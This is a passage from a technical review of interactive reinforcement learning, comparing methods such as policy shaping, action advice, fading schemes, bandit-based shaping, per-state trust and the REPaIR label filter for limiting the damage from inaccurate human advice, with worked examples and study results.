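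The study shows that Advise can benefit from ordinary people's labels, but not how the benefit changes with the labels' accuracy, because Cederborg and colleagues assumed a consistency of 0.7 instead of measuring it. They also tested no rival methods, so action biasing or control sharing might have done as well with the same labels.

### Advise compared with obeying spoken suggestions

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) compared policy shaping with their own method in a study with people. In their method, the agent obeys a spoken suggestion such as "right" and repeats that action for a set number of steps. The name refers to the idea that an object keeps moving until a force acts on it. The agent also stores the suggestion for every state it passes through during those steps and obeys it on later visits. A newer suggestion for the same state replaces the old one.

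Each of 24 participants trained both kinds of agent, half starting with one and half with the other. The agent had to find an injured person in a building with a radiation leak and bring them to the exit. Participants spent less time training the action-advice agent, which earned more reward and needed fewer steps. They also found it less frustrating and more intelligent. All of these differences were statistically significant. Participants gave both agents about the same number of instructions.

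The study compares two whole systems, so it does not show which method is less affected by mistakes. The policy shaping agent received labels, which carry less information than the suggestions the other agent received. Krening and Feigh do not report accuracy, but if people's labels were also less accurate than their suggestions, as in Mountain Car, the policy shaping agent had a second disadvantage.

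The software could also introduce errors. Both agents relied on speech recognition, but the policy shaping agent also needed a program, trained on film reviews, to classify remarks as positive or negative. If the program misclassified a remark, the agent received a wrong label even if the person had judged correctly.

Krening and Feigh also tested the methods with a simulated trainer. Policy shaping with labels on 98% of steps learned more slowly than their method with suggestions on 20% of steps. They call the two kinds of input equivalent because both came from the same table of advised actions, but the suggestions carried more information. The table also contained sensible advice for every cell, so the test is little evidence of how either method handles a bad trainer.

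One result does concern wrong advice. When the agent repeated each suggestion for five steps instead of one, it did better at first but earned less in later episodes. It had carried some suggestions into cells where following them meant walking into a wall, and it kept walking into the wall until the simulated trainer happened to give new advice there. Krening and Feigh argue that a person would see the problem and correct it quickly. This is plausible while someone is watching, but if the trainer leaves, the agent keeps following the stored suggestion because it never checks it against its own Q-values.

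They also question whether every departure from the optimal policy is a mistake. In their simulation, the shortest route passed close to the radiation and earned 102 points, while a slightly longer route that avoided it earned 100. By the definition of consistency, a trainer who prefers the longer route gives some wrong advice, though many people would consider that route the better choice. Krening and Feigh want the agent to respect such preferences, even if it earns a slightly lower reward.

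Their agent always obeys, partly because they had found in earlier work that people became more frustrated when an agent followed advice only with some probability and so seemed to ignore them. Control sharing and many ways of reusing stored advice rely on this partial obedience to limit the harm from mistaken advice, so they may make people less willing to keep training the agent.

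## Ways to limit the damage from wrong advice

An agent usually can't tell in advance which advice is wrong, but it can gradually reduce the influence of all advice, check the advice against its own experience, or try to correct the advice before using it. Some of these methods guarantee that the agent eventually learns the best policy, regardless of what the trainer said. They don't guarantee how long this will take, so the agent can still lose a great deal of reward in the meantime.

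### Fading influence where training has stopped

The simplest form of fading lowers a single weight on the advice after every episode. That works badly if the trainer steps in halfway through or comments on only part of the task. For live training, Knox and Stone therefore built a module that gives advice more influence in situations where the trainer has recently been active.

The module spreads a grid of reference points over the possible situations. For each point i, the number f_i (between 0 and 1) is higher the closer the current situation is to that point. A second number between 0 and 1, the trace e_i, records how recently training took place nearby. The influence weight is

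β = c × (Σ e_i f_i) / (Σ f_i)

This is an average of the traces, in which nearby points count most, multiplied by a constant c that sets the maximum. During training, each trace grows:

e_i ← min(1, e_i + 0.2 f_i)

On all other time steps, every trace shrinks by a fixed factor.

If each cell in the corridor had its own reference point, five training steps in cell 2 would raise its trace to the maximum of 1, and further training there would have no effect on it. The weight B in Griffith and colleagues' experiments had no such cap. Suppose the agent has correct Q-values, and the trainer mistakenly approves of moving left in cell 2 twenty times and then leaves. With a label value of 1, the uncapped bias starts at 20, falls by 0.001 per step and takes about 16,600 steps to drop below 3.42, where it stops misleading the agent. With a maximum bias of 5 and traces that shrink by 0.1% per step, the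 same drop takes 380 steps, and approvals after the fifth do not lengthen it.

However, the module does not account for the quality of the training, so a trainer who keeps repeating a misconception keeps the trace at 1. Knox and Stone also set c high. It was 2 for control sharing in Mountain Car, and any weight of 1 or more means full control, so the trainer's model chose every action in a freshly trained area until the traces there had halved. They did not test the module with a bad trainer.

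Once the trainer stops, the influence fades towards zero and the agent can learn the best policy from the environment's reward. The module puts no limit on the reward lost before then. Knox and Stone doubted that anyone could prove much about such a scheme without fragile assumptions about the trainer.

### Policy-invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues fade the advice on a fixed schedule, which the trainer cannot prolong. In policy-invariant explicit shaping, the agent keeps two tables. It learns Q from the environment's reward with SARSA, as it would without a trainer. It learns the second table, Φ, from the advice with its sign reversed, like the learned potential in reward shaping. It then takes the action with the highest

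Q(s, a) − ξ Φ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. From then on, the agent learns by ordinary SARSA. If it keeps exploring enough for SARSA to converge, it finds the best policy however bad the advice was.

Action biasing adds only the trainer's opinion of the next move, whereas this method adds all the discounted approval the agent can expect from that move onwards. Approval several moves away can therefore attract the agent. But this also brings back the loops of reward shaping, because for any fixed ξ, the total Q − ξΦ equals the value the agent would learn if ξ times the advice were part of its reward.

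Suppose the corridor's trainer makes only one mistake, approving of moving left in cell 2. As in reward shaping, pacing beats going to the goal above a threshold of about 2.2, but here the threshold applies to the label value multiplied by ξ. If the label value is 3, episodes last at most 100 steps, both tables have settled, and the agent doesn't explore, it paces for 13 episodes when C is 50 and for 2 when C is 5. Once ξ is low enough, the agent can go straight to the goal, because its Q-values never included the approvals.

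Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice only in their 2 × 2 grid, where the trainer rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent still found the best policy. Good advice sped up learning only slightly in this grid, since even an agent without advice solves the task within a few episodes. In the 20 × 20 grid and Cart-Pole, where they tested only good advice, the agent clearly learned faster than one without advice.

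C was chosen separately for each kind of advice. In the small grid, the best value was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is cannot choose C this way. In the 20 × 20 grid, C was 100 and an episode could last 10,000 steps. Bad advice there could have wasted up to a million steps before ξ reached zero, and the guarantee about the agent's final policy would still have held.

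### Dropping advice that earns less reward

Najar and Chetouani list judging the advice as the last of five steps in an early-1980s framework for advice-taking programs. One way to do this is to compare the reward the agent earns with and without the advice.

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed schedule with a comparison between the advice and the agent's own policy. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses which of the two to follow. In the simplest version, it chooses either with equal probability until the average return from the advice falls below the average from its own policy, then permanently stops using the advice.

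Early returns can make mediocre advice look excellent. Satsangi and Behboudian show this in a 20 × 20 grid where each step gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal in the far corner gives 100. Their "friendly but sub-optimal" trainer leads the agent to a nearer corner, which gives 5 and ends the episode. Following this advice gives a return of about 3, compared with about 96 for going to the goal, but an agent that has not yet found the goal can wander for 2,000 steps and get a return of −200. An agent that mostly chose whichever option had earned more so far kept following the advice.

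The simplest version would eventually drop this advice, but could take a long time to do so. Suppose the agent's own policy fails 50 times, at −200 each, before it starts to earn 96 every time. It then needs about 110 successes to raise its average above 3. Since the agent follows the advice in half of all episodes, getting those successes takes about 220 more episodes.

Satsangi and Behboudian built two versions that predict future returns. Both fit a curve to the past returns of each option, the advice and the agent's own policy. They allow the curve only to rise because they assume the agent improves with practice. One version chooses the option with the higher optimistic estimate. The other chooses at random until the optimistic estimate for the advice is lower than the pessimistic estimate for the agent's own policy.

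With the friendly trainer, the first of these versions found the best policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and the second took longer. When the trainer rewarded moves away from the goal, the advice briefly distracted both, but the simplest version ignored it from the start. When the advice was good, all three learned faster than the agent without advice.

The predictions depend on the assumption that the return from each option is determined only by how often the agent has tried that option. This is doubtful because the agent's own policy also learns from the episodes in which the agent follows the advice, which is how advice is supposed to help.

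In principle, these methods could limit the reward lost during learning. Satsangi and Behboudian define the right measure of this loss, regret, as the difference between the total return from the best possible sequence of choices and the total the agent earns. However, they do not prove a limit on regret for their methods. Their guarantee concerns the final policy and relies on the agent never giving up its own learning. Comparing whole episodes also has the same weakness as policy reuse, because one wrong suggestion in an otherwise excellent set hardly lowers the average.

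### Agreement with the agent's own policy

In *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, Sridharan (2011) compared policies instead of returns. According to Knox and Stone, the influence weight in action biasing is higher the more often the model of the trainer and the agent's Q-values favour the same action. They report that action biasing improved learning in keepaway, a simulated football task in which three players keep the ball from two opponents. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues write that Sridharan's agent compares the trainer's policy with several policies learned from the reward, which can take a lot of memory in large tasks.

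Early in training, how often the agent and trainer agree is a poor measure of the trainer's accuracy. An agent that still chooses at random among four actions agrees with a flawless trainer only a quarter of the time, so weighting advice by agreement gives the trainer little influence when the agent most needs help. By the time the two agree, the agent has learned most of what the trainer could teach it.

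A rule that weights advice by how often the trainer agrees with the agent misses isolated misconceptions if it measures agreement over the whole task. In a corridor of 100 cells, a trainer who is wrong about one cell agrees with a fully trained agent in the other 99, so the advice keeps almost its full weight in the cell where it is wrong. Because high agreement keeps the weight high, the rule doesn't guarantee anything about the final policy unless the advice's influence also fades.

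### Trusting a trainer in some states but not others

Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, estimate trust separately for each state. Their agent receives suggested actions and scores each one from 0 to 1 in three ways:

- Consistency depends on the last ten suggestions in the same state. If all ten name the same action, it scores 1. If eight do, it scores 0.6, and at five or fewer it scores 0.
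- Past success depends on the best return the agent has ever earned in an episode with this suggestion, on a scale from the lowest to the highest such return for any suggestion.
- Behavioural cues are signs of doubt in the trainer, such as a slow response or a restless face.

The agent's trust in the suggestion is the lowest of the three scores. It rejects the suggestion with probability

max(1 − trust, t)

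where t is its confidence in its own policy. This confidence rises to 1 as training goes on, so even advice that passes every check loses its influence in the end. The guarantee about the final policy is therefore the same as with other fading methods, and there is none about the reward lost on the way.

Scherf and colleagues first tested the method in a 4 × 5 grid, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for stepping into a fire. A simulated trainer made suggestions during the first 20 episodes and was wrong in only one state. Scherf and colleagues compared the method with an agent whose trust fell over time at the same rate in every state, and with one that learned without advice.

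When the wrong suggestions varied at random, the agent that judged advice by its consistency and past success learned faster than both the agent with uniformly falling trust and the agent without advice. When the trainer made the same wrong suggestion every time, this agent did no better than the one with uniformly falling trust, and both learned more slowly than the agent without advice. A repeated mistake is perfectly consistent, and the agent can't detect it from past success until it has earned more by doing something else.

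Adding simulated behavioural cues solved this problem, and the agent then learned faster than all the others. But the cues were wrong only 5% of the time. When half of the wrong suggestions came with signs of certainty, the agent again learned more slowly than without advice.

Scherf and colleagues also had 28 people advise a robot that sorted objects into boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense, but the objects and boxes were coloured in a way that suggested sorting by colour. People mostly gave good advice about the general steps, such as going to an object and grasping it, but often chose the wrong box. Scherf and colleagues replayed this advice to learning agents for eight episodes. The version of their method that used only consistency and past success learned significantly faster than both an agent whose trust in the advice fell uniformly and an agent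 without advice.

Sorting by colour is also a misconception, but the consistency check probably worked here, despite the result in the grid, because the robot's state included the object's weight and not its colour. Two objects of the same weight but different colours looked identical to the robot, so a person who sorted faithfully by colour would appear to contradict themselves. If the state had included colour, the same mistakes would have looked consistent.

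### Correcting labels before using them

Reversing a wrong label prevents the same harm as rejecting it and also gives the agent a correct label. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues try to reverse wrong labels with REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), a filter that revises labels before passing them to another method. Scherf and colleagues adapted their score for past success from REPaIR.

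After each episode, the agent records the total reward for every labelled action it took and keeps the highest total for each. For an approved action, trust in the label is

(highest total for this action − lowest recorded) / (highest recorded − lowest recorded)

where the lowest and highest are taken over all actions on record. For a disapproved action, trust is 1 minus this number. If trust reaches an upper threshold, the agent keeps the label, and if it is at or below a lower threshold, the agent reverses it. In between, it ignores the label.

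The simulated test used the task described earlier, in which the agent puts four objects in one bin and two in another. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues gave the filtered methods a single trust setting of 0.8 and compared each with ten settings of the same method without the filter. The table shows in how many of these ten comparisons the filter made a significant difference to total reward.

| States labelled correctly | Control sharing: better / worse with filter | Action biasing: better / worse with filter | Policy shaping: better / worse with filter |
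|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

The filter helped most when most states had wrong labels. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that it matched or improved performance at 83% of accuracy levels for control sharing and action biasing, and at all levels for policy shaping. They count a level as a success if performance was no worse with the filter at most settings. Control sharing at 80% accuracy therefore counts, although the filter improved none of the ten settings and harmed four.

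The results for policy shaping also make the filter look better than they should. Five of the ten settings used an assumed consistency Ĉ below 0.5, which makes the agent treat approval as disapproval. With flawless labels, the filter improved results at six settings, probably including the five where the unfiltered agent was inverting correct labels.

REPaIR fell well short of a perfect filter, which would make labels that are always wrong as useful as labels that are always right. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that filtered control sharing beat plain Q-learning only when at least 80% of states had correct labels, and the other two filtered methods did so only when at least 60% did. So at lower accuracies, the filter mainly reduced the harm from settings that relied too heavily on the trainer.

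The filter can also spoil correct labels, because a high total reward shows only that an action is compatible with success. If the bins start empty, filling them without a mistake earns 94. Putting in one object too many, taking it out again and then finishing earns 92. Ending the task with the wrong numbers of objects earns −10 at best, so on a scale from 0 for the lowest total to 1 for the highest, the unnecessary move scores at least 0.98. If the trainer correctly disapproves of that move, trust in the label is at most 0.02. The lower threshold was 0.05 for control sharing and policy shaping, so both would turn this disapproval into approval. For action biasing the threshold was 0, and the agent would ignore the label. This may be one reason the filter often did harm when the labels were flawless.

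These thresholds don't depend on the trainer's accuracy, but the designer has to set them for each task and method. The filter doesn't change the environment's reward, so it doesn't by itself change which policy is best. It adds no guarantee about the final policy or the reward lost during learning.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tested REPaIR with policy shaping on a real robot arm, which had to find and grasp a cup on a 4 × 4 grid. The trainer was a camera system that approved when the gripper moved closer to the cup. Its mistakes were systematic, because the gripper hid the cup completely in 25% of positions and partly in another 12.5%. Over 40 episodes, the agent with the REPaIR filter scored 1,788 on average. Policy shaping without the filter did nearly as well, at 1,680, when it assumed a fairly reliable trainer (Ĉ = 0.8), but scored 1,027 with Ĉ at 0.2. That lowest score is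 weak evidence for the filter, because an agent with Ĉ at 0.2 reverses labels that are mostly correct. There were only five runs of each, and the differences were not statistically significant.

### Why early help and protection conflict

Advice is most valuable at the start, when the agent has the least experience to judge it by. In Knox and Stone's live tests, agents earned more reward over the whole run when human training began in the first episode than when it began after 20 or 25 episodes. Yu and colleagues also found early advice more useful. A method that uses advice only after confirming that it is reliable misses this early period.

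An agent can need many episodes to judge advice. Satsangi and Behboudian use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and following the advice earns 0.1 less per episode than ignoring it. The agent would have to follow the bad advice for about 740 episodes, and ignore it for another 740, before the 95% intervals around the two averages reliably separated and it could drop the advice. After 20 episodes of each, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 or more.

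A stricter agent, which drops advice as soon as it seems to hurt, can discard good advice by chance. Suppose the agent wins 60% of games with the advice and 40% without it, and plays one game each way. It has a 16% chance of losing with the advice and winning without it. Satsangi and Behboudian's simplest rule would then make it abandon a good trainer permanently after two games. They give this risk as one reason for their more cautious versions.

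Knox and Stone wanted the agent to respond quickly and visibly to the trainer's feedback, but also to keep what it had already learned so that the trainer could comment on it. These goals conflict because responding fully means abandoning the learned policy. As a compromise, their module gradually increases the trainer's influence as training continues.

Behavioural cues avoid part of this problem because hesitation is visible from the first suggestion, before the agent has earned any reward. In a second sorting task by Scherf and colleagues, people knew that weight mattered but had to guess the weight of some unfamiliar objects. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for these objects and 1.17 seconds for familiar ones. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the software had trouble reading the faces of seven participants with beards.

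But response times reveal doubt, and people can be wrong without doubting themselves. In the version of the colour task where people weren't told whether the robot had sorted correctly, the choice of box was the part they often got wrong, yet they chose boxes slightly faster (1.60 seconds) than they gave advice about the general steps (1.81 seconds).
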